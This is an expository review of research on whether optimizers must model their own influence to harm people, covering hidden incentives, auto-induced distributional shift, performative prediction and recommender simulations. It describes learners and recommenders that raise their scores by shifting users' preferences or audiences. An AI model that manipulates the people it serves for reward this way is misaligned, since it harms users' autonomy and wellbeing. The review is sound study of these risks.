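# Whether an optimizer must model its own effects on the world to cause dangerous outcomes

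## The question and the distinctions it needs

Many computer systems are designed to increase a number. A news site's recommender picks the headlines that get clicks, and a chatbot's developers train it to give answers that people approve of. But the people who click and approve can change. What someone reads today alters what they will click on tomorrow, so a system can increase its number either by serving people better or by changing them so that they click or approve more. The best-known version of this worry is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that social media feeds make their users more predictable.

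The question is whether a system must represent its own influence on people before it can do serious harm through that influence. To represent its influence, a system must have some internal description of how its actions change people and use that description when choosing what to do. If harm requires such a description, simple learners are safe in this respect, and safety researchers can concentrate on systems sophisticated enough to predict human reactions. Otherwise, simple learners are not safe, and inspecting a system and finding no plan to manipulate people provides little evidence that it is safe. Representation might also be unnecessary for harm but make it faster or better aimed.

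### Optimizers, blind and otherwise

An optimizer is any process that searches among options and keeps those that score higher on some measure, whether or not it represents anything. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the word more narrowly, for a system that searches internally according to an explicitly represented objective. The paper gives a bottle cap as an example of something that is not an optimizer. The cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched among possible shapes, but it does no searching itself. The paper treats plants similarly, because evolution selected the heuristics by which they grow and the plants themselves pursue no goal.

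That narrower definition suits their purpose of asking when a trained network contains its own search. It is less useful here for two reasons. First, a company that keeps whichever version of its product earned more clicks exerts pressure on its users even if no component of the product represents an objective. Second, a system can represent its objective without representing its influence. A training algorithm may contain an exact formula for its prediction error, and so count as an optimizer for Hubinger and colleagues, but contain nothing about how readers react to what they see.

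Blind selection keeps whatever scored well, without representing why it scored well. A planner predicts the effects of its possible actions and uses those predictions to choose. A myopic learner updates only on the immediate reward of each action. An outer loop is a slower process that compares whole learners, or versions of a system, and keeps the better ones. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports experiments that pair a myopic learner with an outer loop, and describes how the outer loop can reveal incentives that myopia hides.

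### Two headlines

Suppose a site can show a reader one of two headlines each morning. The reader clicks headline A with probability 0.5 every time. The probability of a click on headline B starts at 0.3, rises by 0.1 with each showing and stops rising at 0.8. The expected clicks add up as follows.

| Showing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
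| Chance of a click on B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total if the site always shows A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Total if the site always shows B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

If a myopic learner tries each headline once, on enough similar readers to measure the rates, it finds 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B and keeps A.

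Suppose an outer loop compares two fixed recommenders, one that always shows headline A and one that always shows headline B. If the loop compares their total clicks before the fifth showing, it keeps A. At the fifth showing, the totals are equal at 2.5. From the sixth showing onwards, it keeps B, whose lead grows to 1.5 clicks by the tenth. The loop only stores and compares two running totals. When it keeps B, it does so because exposure has increased the reader's taste for B, but nothing in the loop describes the reader or that change.

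A planner that has the rule for B built in and plans over ten showings picks B immediately. It makes the same choice as the outer loop without first showing B to anyone, and it could do the same for a headline nobody has shown yet, provided its rule covers that headline. The choice also depends on how far ahead the planner looks, since one with a perfect rule and a horizon of four showings picks A.

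The myopic learner can switch to B even without an outer loop. If it keeps testing B occasionally and judges by recent clicks, it will find B at 0.6 after three tests and switch. The click totals don't show whether B is harmful. They would be the same if B were a conspiracy theory or a column on chamber music that takes a week to appreciate.

### Three grades of influence

Influence is uncredited when a system changes people as a side effect that plays no part in what its training rewards or selects. Influence is credited when training or selection favours the behaviour because the change in people raises the score, whether or not the system represents that change. Influence is planned when the system predicts how people will respond to its actions and acts on that prediction. Among the processes above, the outer loop that keeps B produces credited influence, and the planner produces planned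 influence.

An uncredited case requires a variant of the example in which A's appeal also grows, from 0.5 by 0.05 with each showing, up to 0.8. The myopic learner tries each headline once and keeps A, as it would have if A had stayed at 0.5. The reader, who was at first as likely as not to click, ends up clicking four times in five. The learner has changed the reader, but the change is uncredited because it did not affect the selection. An outer loop that checks after ten showings also keeps A, because A now gets 6.95 expected clicks against B's 6.5. If A had stayed at 0.5, the loop would have kept B, so here the influence is credited. The headline and the change in the reader are the same in both cases, so whether the influence is credited depends on the selection process and cannot be determined from the behaviour alone. The test is whether the selection would have been the same if the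 person had not changed.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) puts a similar test into mathematical form. It uses a diagram with nodes for the system's decision, features of the world and the score, and arrows for cause and effect. A diagram allows what the paper calls an instrumental control incentive on a feature, such as a user's opinion, exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that feature to the score. This definition explicitly excludes side effects. Even if every optimal course of action changed the user's opinion in a particular direction, there would be no such incentive if no path of arrows led from the opinion to the score. The myopic learner in the variant is in this position, because what it shows today changes what the user wants to see tomorrow, but its score is today's click.

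In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a system influences a person if it makes the person's preferences, or more generally whatever governs the person's evaluations, develop differently than they would have under an imagined policy of inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it has this effect. The paper notes that this definition is broader than those built on causal diagrams. Under it, even the myopic learner in the variant has an incentive to influence the reader, because the best policy for immediate clicks is to show A, and showing A changes the reader. The grades used here follow the narrower definition, because the broader one does not distinguish harm that raised the score from harm that was only a side effect of raising it.

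Papers define "intent" differently. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls influence intentional when the system has an incentive for it and exerts it, which covers credited influence in general. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates intent from incentive and attributes intent only when the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which matches planned influence. The paper concedes that there is no agreed way to detect such intent, since the models of the world inside a language model are implicit and hard to access. One proposal it discusses is to change how people respond and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. An outer loop would also pass this test given enough rounds, so the test identifies a planner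 only if the system adapts before any new results come in.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that uncredited influence can still be harmful, because a system with no incentive to change people can still change them by accident. This is safe only if the people are what the paper calls stable, meaning that undirected pushes are unlikely to do damage. They compare this to a puzzle box, which can be taken apart by pressing the right places in the right way but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be stable in this way, and they admit that proving stability remains an open problem.

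Clickbait is a case where the undirected push does damage. In a small model that Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe, a recommender that counts only the next click always serves clickbait, which wins the click but reduces the user's trust in later recommendations. A recommender with a longer horizon would take the lost trust into account and stop. But a longer horizon can also make it worthwhile to influence the user. In another of their examples, exposing a man named Bob to conspiracy theories gives a reward of −100 the first time and +100 each time after that, once he has become a believer, so the total reward becomes positive at the third step.

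### Why a user model is a separate matter

A user model represents what a person is like or wants. A system may have a user model without a representation of influence, or the reverse, though the two are easily confused. In the headline example, a table with the entries "A: 0.5, B: 0.3" is a user model. It is accurate on the morning the site creates it, but it contains no information about how a week of B would affect the user.

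Commercial recommenders often have this form. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a common design that learns one list of numbers for each item and another for each viewer's preferences, and recommends by matching the two. Such a system may capture a viewer's tastes in great detail, but it treats them as fixed. Its recommendations can therefore change those tastes without any part of the system representing that effect.

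Everitt and colleagues separate the two in their diagram of a recommender, which has one node for the system's model of the user's opinions and another for the opinions after the posts have influenced them. Only the influenced opinions lie on a path from the choice of posts to the clicks. Their remedy uses a user model. If designers reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the original user, rather than for actual clicks, the recommender gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. This works only if the predictions are about the user before he or she read the earlier posts. A system can therefore model a person in detail without having an incentive to change that person. Conversely, the outer loop in the headline example selected for a change in readers without having a model of them.

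### Predictions that change what they predict

The general mathematical setting for these cases is performative prediction, the study of predictions that alter their own target. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, introduce it with a bank that rates a loan applicant as risky, charges a high interest rate for that reason and so makes default more likely. Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results once people act on its predictions. The performative risk of the model is its average error on the world it has itself brought about:

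PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ(z; θ) is the error on case z. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one induces. Retraining comes to rest there. A model is performatively optimal if its performative risk is the lowest of all. As *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains the difference, stability is a judgement in hindsight on the data one has induced, whereas optimality involves a comparison with the data that would have resulted from a different model.

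Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap with a biased coin. A visible feature X is +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX. The coefficient μ is the effect of X without the forecast, and ε is how strongly the forecast shifts the coin's odds. Under squared error, the best fit to data gathered while the model uses θ is μ + εθ, so repeated retraining settles where θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). The performative risk is ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

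When μ = 0.2, ε = 0.2 and X = +1, the coin lands heads 70% of the time under a forecast that ignores X (θ = 0). Retraining from there moves θ to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, converging on 0.25, where the model predicts heads 75% of the time and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. This forecast is perfectly calibrated, and it has raised the chance of heads by five percentage points. The optimum is θ = ⅓, where the model predicts about 83% and the coin lands heads about 77% of the time. This model systematically overstates the chance of heads, but its average error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

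All three grades appear in this example. Retraining shifts the coin without credit, because each round only fits the data it is given. A process that deployed many values of θ and kept the one with the lowest realised error would drift towards ⅓ without a formula for how the coin responds. This is credited influence. A system with that formula could compute ⅓ in advance.

Blind retraining can do badly even by its own measure. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which, for a certain range of sensitivity to the forecasts, retraining converges to the point where performative risk is highest. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that deploying the same model twice induces the same data both times. Headline B breaks that assumption because the reader has changed between its first showing and its third. Cases in which people's history affects how they respond need a model that represents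 change over time, such as the one Carroll, Foote and colleagues use.

### What counts as a dangerous outcome

The dangerous outcomes at issue range from harm to one person to harm across a society. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes harms to individual users, from poor decisions to severe psychological harm, including self-harm and psychosis associated with AI use. Dean and colleagues add addiction among individual users of recommender systems and growing radicalization across society.

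A predictive model can contribute to a death without representing the people who use it or its effect on them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of the performative prediction literature, discusses models that estimate a hospital patient's chance of dying. A high estimate may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies, which confirms the estimate. The review contrasts this with a model that predicts readmission to hospital, where a high-risk warning prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient at home and makes the prediction false. Judged by accuracy alone, the model that contributed to a death looks better than the one that helped prevent an illness. Closer statistical checks might not expose the problem either, because *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that actively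 shape their data and still make predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. The mortality example shows how such harm can occur but doesn't establish how often it does. The harm in that example also depends on a doctor trusting the estimate, and many of these harms likewise depend on someone's decision.

The standard of proof depends on the scale of the claimed harm. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss a definition on which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it. They point out that the person's earlier state is a poor guide to how they would have fared without the action, because people change anyway, often for the better. For a single user, the comparison is difficult but manageable. Investigators may have a record of what the system showed or wrote, and they can compare the user with similar people who met a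 different version. One well-documented case is then enough to show that a kind of harm is possible. One case proves very little about a society, because the claim concerns an average shift across millions of people. Most of them use several such systems and hear from many other sources, and no unaffected population remains for comparison. Operators hold the data that might settle the question, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues observe that they rarely permit research that could damage their reputation.

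## A click predictor that changes its own audience

Krueger and colleagues consider a recommender whose operators judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can rise because it has learned more about its users or because they have become easier to predict. They use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learner's future inputs, such as its users, that its own behaviour causes. Snowfall changes the inputs to a crash predictor that learned from summer data, but this shift is not auto-induced because the predictor did not cause the snow. A working collision alarm does cause a shift, which is welcome because drivers who hear the alarm brake.

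The mix of people who read a news site can change, as when inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. A reader's interests can also change. For example, seeing a fake story can make it seem more accurate, which presumably makes similar stories more attractive.

Krueger and colleagues asked whether changing only the training procedure, while keeping the same measure of success, could lead a learner that behaves as intended to start exploiting such shifts. A shorter 2019 workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, had already raised the problem and included a simple test and a proposed remedy.

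### Incentives that are present but hidden

In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to identify which incentives are present. Whether an incentive is revealed also depends on the learning algorithm, so two systems with the same scoring rule and the same users can behave differently.

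Suppose some readers of a news site are harder to predict than others. Driving them away would raise a recommender's accuracy, so there is an incentive to do it. This incentive can stay hidden from a myopic recommender, but an outer loop that compares recommenders after many clicks can reveal it. Even then, the recommenders may not pursue it, for instance because it is too hard to learn which articles drive those readers away. Machine learning researchers already hide an incentive in this sense when they keep a model's test data out of its training data, since the model could otherwise score well by fitting the answers.

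Hiding an incentive does not rule out the behaviour, which can still occur as uncredited influence. Krueger and colleagues nevertheless often prefer hiding the incentive to giving a system an incentive to preserve people's preferences, because preferences should be free to change in response to good arguments and evidence.

It is hard to tell which incentives a learner's training has revealed, because a learner that never drives readers away may have no revealed incentive to do so or may have failed to learn how. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two environments so simple that they could be confident a learner would pursue any revealed incentive. In both, a learner passes if it ignores the opportunity to change its own future inputs.

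### Population-based training

The main outer loop in the experiments is population-based training, an existing method that trains many learners in parallel. It repeats four steps:

1. Each learner trains in its own copy of the environment for a fixed number of steps, which is the interval.
2. The loop scores every learner.
3. The loop overwrites the lowest-scoring 20% of learners with copies of learners from the highest-scoring 20%. The copies include everything those learners have learned as well as settings such as the learning rate.
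4. The loop makes small random changes to the settings, and training resumes.

Many outer loops adjust only the settings. This one also copies the parameters the learners have learned, so it can directly preserve any that shift the environment in a learner's favour. In both unit tests, the score in step 2 is the learner's result at the last step of the interval, not its total over the interval.

### Two unit tests

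In the prediction test, the learner guesses two random numbers at every step. Both have an average of zero, so the best guess for each is zero. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first ordinarily has a variance of σ², but if the learner's guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number is exactly zero at the next step.

A learner that always guesses zero for both numbers has an expected squared error of 1 + σ² per step. One that guesses zero for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second has an expected error of about 1.25 per step once the variance of the first number has disappeared. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the error at each step and removes σ² from the error at the next, so it lowers the long-run error whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. Ordinary training doesn't move the learner towards this guess, because the current guess has no effect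 on the current numbers and each update pulls the guess back towards zero.

The dilemma test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous action. The rewards are as follows.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

The learner can't observe its previous action, but whatever that action was, defecting earns ½ more now than cooperating, so a myopic learner should defect. However, cooperating now adds 1 to the reward at the next step, so a learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, compared with −½ for one that always defects. Cooperation represents the unwanted behaviour here because it gives up present reward to obtain a more favourable environment later.

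Learners without an outer loop almost always passed both tests. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training with large populations, the learners often failed. Failure became more likely as the interval became shorter and as the population grew (they tested 10, 100 and 1,000 learners in the dilemma). A large population is more likely to contain a few learners that do unusually well by changing their environment, and a short interval gives the loop more opportunities to copy them.

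These learners are too small to represent their own influence. In the prediction test, the learner is two adjustable numbers, its two guesses. In the dilemma test, it is a single number that sets the probability of defecting. The outer loop only scores the learners, copies them and changes them at random. The tests are therefore clear evidence that selection on results can produce credited influence in a system that has no description of that influence. They involve no people and no harm, and Krueger and colleagues designed them to make the rewarded manipulation easy to find.

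### Why the outer loop made learners fail

One explanation is that an outer loop works over a longer time scale than the learner, as in the headline example. Krueger and colleagues tested this by replacing population-based training with an outer loop that optimised the sum of rewards over the whole interval. This produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even with a one-step interval. A longer time scale can't explain that result, because the outer loop then covers no more time than the learner does.

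Their other explanation is that what a learner does now correlates with what it did before. A learner that tends to cooperate has probably just cooperated, so it is probably in the better row of the table. At any given step a steady cooperator scores 0 and a steady defector scores −½, so a loop that compares scores from a single step will still tend to favor the cooperator. Krueger and colleagues express this informally as a thought: if I am cooperating, I probably cooperated last time too, so my reward should be higher. No part of the algorithm does this reasoning; the loop copies whatever scored well, and the scores reflect the correlation.

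Krueger and colleagues' appendix gives a small example with five learners that all start by cooperating, an interval of one step and no inner loop. Learner 1 then switches to defection. The appendix traces the first two steps, and applying the same rules to the next four gives the following table.

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | What the loop does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, ½ | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 1 onto 2 |
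| 2 | Defects, −½ | Defects, ½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 2 onto 1 |
| 3 | Defects, −½ | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator onto 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator onto 1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator onto 2 |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator onto 2 |

A defector earns a bonus only on the first step in each environment. After that it scores lower than the cooperators, and by the sixth step all five learners cooperate again.

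In the reverse case, everyone defects and one learner switches to cooperation. It scores −1 on its first step, the lowest score in the population, so the loop immediately overwrites it. In this simplified setting, selection at every step can preserve cooperation but can't start it from a single cooperator. The cooperation has to come from learners that already tended to cooperate. This fits the finding that large populations fail more often, since each learner in the real tests starts with a random tendency.

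### Failure without an outer loop

If correlation is enough, a learner might fail the dilemma test without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues found an example in Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. They set its discount rate to zero, so that future rewards had no weight, and had it choose at random one step in ten.

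The two rows of the table are not equally common. If they were, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, and the learner would defect. A learner that has been cooperating mostly gets 0 for cooperating again. When it tries defecting, it gets ½ at first, and the estimate for defecting may rise above the estimate for cooperating. If it keeps defecting, it then gets −½ each time, which pulls the estimate for defecting back down. In three of the five runs in the main text, the two estimates stayed close and the learner cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time.

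This result is more fragile than the ones with an outer loop. Of 30 runs, including those five, ten failed. Krueger and colleagues also had to start the learner in the cooperative state and give it one artificial memory of being punished for defecting. Without that kind of set-up, it always learned to defect. When the failure occurred, it was still present after 50,000 steps, though they had no proof that it would last indefinitely.

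*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) supplies the theory for cases like this, in which the reward depends on the learner's policy, meaning its overall pattern of choice, as well as on the action it takes. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave a second, visible sum untouched. Whatever is in the closed box, taking the visible sum as well pays more, but players whom the predictor expects to leave it end up richer.

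The dilemma test has the same structure. If a learner settles on cooperating with probability p, its expected reward is p − 1 when it cooperates and p − ½ when it defects. Multiplying both by ten and adding ten gives 10p and 10p + 5, which are the expected payoffs for taking one box and two boxes in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner such as Q-learning settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is the best available given that the learner follows that policy. The theorem assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it eventually stops taking actions it rates as inferior. In the dilemma test, the only ratifiable policy is to defect every time, so a Q-learner that meets these conditions cannot settle on cooperation.

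The learners in the experiment kept choosing a random action one step in ten, which violates the second assumption. Their estimates also stayed so close together that the preferred action could keep changing, so the learners may never have settled on a policy. The theorem limits where such learners can settle but doesn't guarantee that they will. It is also weaker for learners that stop exploring, which can settle on any policy that always takes the same action, including steady cooperation. Setting the discount rate to zero therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, although non-myopic behaviour appears to require unusual conditions when there is no outer loop.

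### The simulated news site

The third experiment is a crude simulation of a news site, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, the program draws a reader, with loyal types appearing more often. The recommender, a small neural network, chooses the type of article for the top position. The reader clicks on an article according to their interests, and the network learns from that click.

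The top article then changes the reader's type in two ways. Loyalty rises or falls in proportion to that type's interest in the article, so unwelcome articles drive readers away. Interest in the article's topic always rises. This rule is based on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with a population of 20 recommenders, each with its own copy of the same starting audience. They compared ordinary training with training in which an outer loop also replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate every ten steps. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers changed faster, and readers' interests changed both faster and more overall. Typically only one type of reader remained after a few hundred steps.

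The network takes the reader's type as an input and predicts what that type will click on, so it has a user model. It does not represent how its choice of article changes readers. The outer loop compares accuracy figures and does not represent readers.

Recommenders with the outer loop changed their audience less than those without it when their accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only relatively strong learners exploit the incentive. Other simulation settings gave similar results only if the initial mix of readers was roughly even and the mix changed faster than the readers' interests.

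The published equations also seem incomplete. They rescale each type's interests to a fixed length before turning them into click probabilities. With ten types of article, this would cap the probability of any click at about 24%, so no recommender could reach 60% accuracy in the ordinary sense. The paper may omit a scaling step or use a different measure of accuracy, and anyone repeating the experiment would have to find out which.

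### What caused the extra drift

Krueger and colleagues wrote drift into the simulation's rules, so it would have occurred with any training method. The recommenders without an outer loop also changed their audiences. Krueger and colleagues claim only that the outer loop increased the drift by rewarding it. If so, the extra drift would be credited influence.

Another possible explanation is that the outer loop only finds better predictors. A better predictor puts articles that readers like at the top more often. Those readers become more loyal and their interest in the topic grows, which increases the drift.

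Comparing recommenders at the same level of accuracy only partly solves this problem. Drift can itself raise accuracy, because an audience with one type of reader left is easier to predict. Two recommenders with the same accuracy may therefore differ in skill, if one has a more varied audience to predict. A cleaner experiment would score every recommender on a fresh copy of the original audience. The outer loop could then reward only better prediction, and if the extra drift disappeared, the reward for changing readers must have caused it.

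Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy close to this experiment. In context swapping, the learners rotate through the copies of the environment, moving to a different copy at every step. A learner that gives up reward to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to the next learner. Because population-based training compares learners with one another, this helps a competitor and makes the original learner less likely to be copied. The method requires more learners than there are steps between rounds of selection, so that no learner returns to the same copy before the next round.

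In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of learners without an outer loop, although cooperation in the dilemma test still reached 20% with ten learners and an interval of one step. It also removed the failures in Q-learning.

In the news simulation, swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far the audience drifted under the outer loop, even though the 20 recommenders and interval of ten met the method's requirement. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable here because the copies of the audience grow apart, and what works for one may not work for another. They may be right, but the same result would be expected if the extra drift came from better prediction and not from any reward for changing readers. The simulation shows that adding an outer loop can make a recommender change its audience more, but the evidence that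 selection rewarded the change comes mainly from the unit tests.

### Later work

Krueger and colleagues posted the paper in September 2020 and have not posted a revision. Researchers have since extended the theory and considered whether the tests could apply to language models.

Bell and colleagues think environments that respond to a learner's policy are common wherever automated systems deal with people. For example, someone may want to watch a cat video but skip it because they know the recommender would offer little else afterwards. The success of a recommendation then depends on the recommender's general behavior as well as the video it offers. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds on Bell and colleagues' results and implements an agent for small Newcomb-like problems. The agent plans for the worst case over a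 set of possible environments. This line of work aims to help agents perform well when the environment depends on their policy, whereas Krueger and colleagues wanted to stop learners from exploiting that dependence.

*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS* proposes using the dilemma test, one of the unit tests, to find out whether a language model pursues incentives to influence its surroundings. Training a model to predict text should produce one that does not pursue them. But the test is hard to apply to a finished language model, because it was made for learning algorithms, which change in response to a reward, and a finished model has to get its goal in some other way.

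A failure would also be hard to interpret. The training text describes many people who give up something now for a later benefit, so a model might cooperate only because it is imitating them. One suggestion in the comments on the post is to run the test on material far from anything in the training data, perhaps in an invented language, where imitation would be a less likely explanation.

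## Simulated recommenders with short and long horizons

In the main experiments of Krueger and colleagues, the recommender learned only from the current click, and the pressure to change readers came from an outer loop. Engineers can also train the recommender itself to maximise engagement over many recommendations. They use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards that follow. With a discount rate of 0.99, for example, a click at the next step counts 99% as much as a click now.

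According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), companies commonly predict the chance that a user will briefly engage with each item and show the item with the highest chance. But interest in longer horizons is growing, and *RecoMind* (2025) describes a way to move from existing click predictors to reinforcement learning over a whole session. Simulations can show what the longer horizon adds, because the experimenter can read the simulated users' preferences directly.

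### Retraining without a long horizon

Recommenders that never look ahead can still affect their users. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step a user picked one item based on its apparent appeal and its position in the recommended list. Four standard types of recommender learned from these choices, and were compared with a random list and an ideal list that ranked items by their true value to the user. In one condition the recommenders trained once, and in the other they retrained at every step on all the choices so far, which their earlier lists had influenced.

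To measure how alike users become, Chaney and colleagues pair each user with the most similar other user and divide the number of items both have chosen by the number that at least one has chosen. If two users have chosen ten items each and share five, the result is 5/15. When the recommender was trained only once, pairs became slightly more alike than under the ideal list, and the difference then faded. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal list did. The effect grew with each cycle, without a matching gain in what users got from the items. Users whose choices had converged most also tended to be served worse.

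This influence is uncredited, as it was when retraining shifted the biased coin. The simulation can't show preference shift, because the users' tastes never change. The harm is that users choose from a narrower range than suits them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment, describes a related loop in which a temporary change to a feed produces new data that alters the later feed.

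*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites Chaney and colleagues' simulation as evidence that even myopic systems can influence users in undesirable ways. It also cites *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang and colleagues, 2019) and *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury and colleagues, 2020) for the same point. All three cited studies rely on hand-written rules for how users behave.

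### The same users under two horizons

In Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' own simulation, tastes can change. Each preference is a direction on a circle, and so is each item. The engagement a user gets from an item is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. At each step the recommender offers one of six mixes of content, and the user picks an item with probability

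P(x) ∝ s(x) · exp(β cos(angle between x and u)),

where s(x) is the share of item x in the mix, u is the user's preference and β measures how consistently the user picks what they like.

β depends on the user's preference, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°, so users near 270° are more predictable. If the mix contains every direction equally, the formula gives an average engagement of about 0.45 per choice at 80° and 0.86 at 270°. Users start near 130°, much closer to the peak with lower engagement.

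After seeing each mix of content, a user expects more of whatever was most common in it and tends to shift towards a preference that such content would satisfy. A recommender can therefore change users' preferences by repeatedly offering content they don't yet like, which reduces engagement at first. This rule for how preferences change adapts an economic model in which people partly choose their preferences for convenience.

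Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained a myopic recommender with a discount rate of 0 and a long-horizon one with a rate of 0.99, and kept everything else the same. Total engagement was 5.71 under the myopic policy and 7.49, or 31% more, under the long-horizon policy. They also scored the items users chose against the preferences those users had at the start. The myopic policy scored 1.99 and the long-horizon policy −0.08. A score near zero means that, on balance, the chosen items were unrelated to the users' original tastes. Both policies shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but the myopic policy shifted them less.

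This is clearer evidence of credited influence than Krueger and colleagues' news site, where better prediction might have explained the extra drift. In this simulation, one step affects the next only through the user's state and the recommender's information about it. The recommender already received good estimates of each user's preferences, so it had little to gain from gathering information, and nearly all the extra engagement must have come from changing users.

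Carroll, Dragan and colleagues gave the recommender these estimates to speed up training. The estimates provided a detailed model of each user, including what the user had probably liked at the start. But no part of the recommender predicted how a given mix would change a user's preferences. Training made choices more likely if high engagement had followed them.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues later proved a result for a simplified world in which a user can switch once, irreversibly, from one set of preferences to another. If some policy gets more reward per step from the changed user, in the long run, than any policy can get while leaving the user unchanged, then every optimal policy changes the user when the horizon is sufficiently long. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will find an optimal policy. It also doesn't imply that short horizons are better in general, as the clickbait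 example shows.

### Natural preference shifts

People's tastes change without a recommender, so a measure of harmful change needs a baseline. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose using natural preference shifts, the changes a user would go through if the recommender chose content at random. Their ideal baseline is how preferences would develop if the user could see and absorb all available content. Random recommendations are a practical substitute because they don't steer the user. In the simulation, preferences drifted towards one of the two predictable regions under random recommendations, while both trained recommenders pushed users towards the other.

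The penalised objective scores each chosen item against three preferences: the user's current one, their initial one, and the one they would have had by then under random recommendations. When the scores are weighted equally, the recommender maximises their sum, so an item does well only if the user would also have liked it without being steered.

| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences | Sum |
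|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalised long-horizon policy has the highest sum, as expected, because it was trained to maximise that sum. Its engagement is 30% lower than that of the unpenalised long-horizon policy, and also lower than the myopic policy's. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call the loss slight, but it might matter to a company whose revenue depends on engagement.

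A longer horizon made the recommender more harmful without the penalty, where it gave the worst sum, and more protective with the penalty, where it gave the best. A penalised myopic policy optimises the three scores only for the current step, so it doesn't account for how today's mix will affect tomorrow's preferences.

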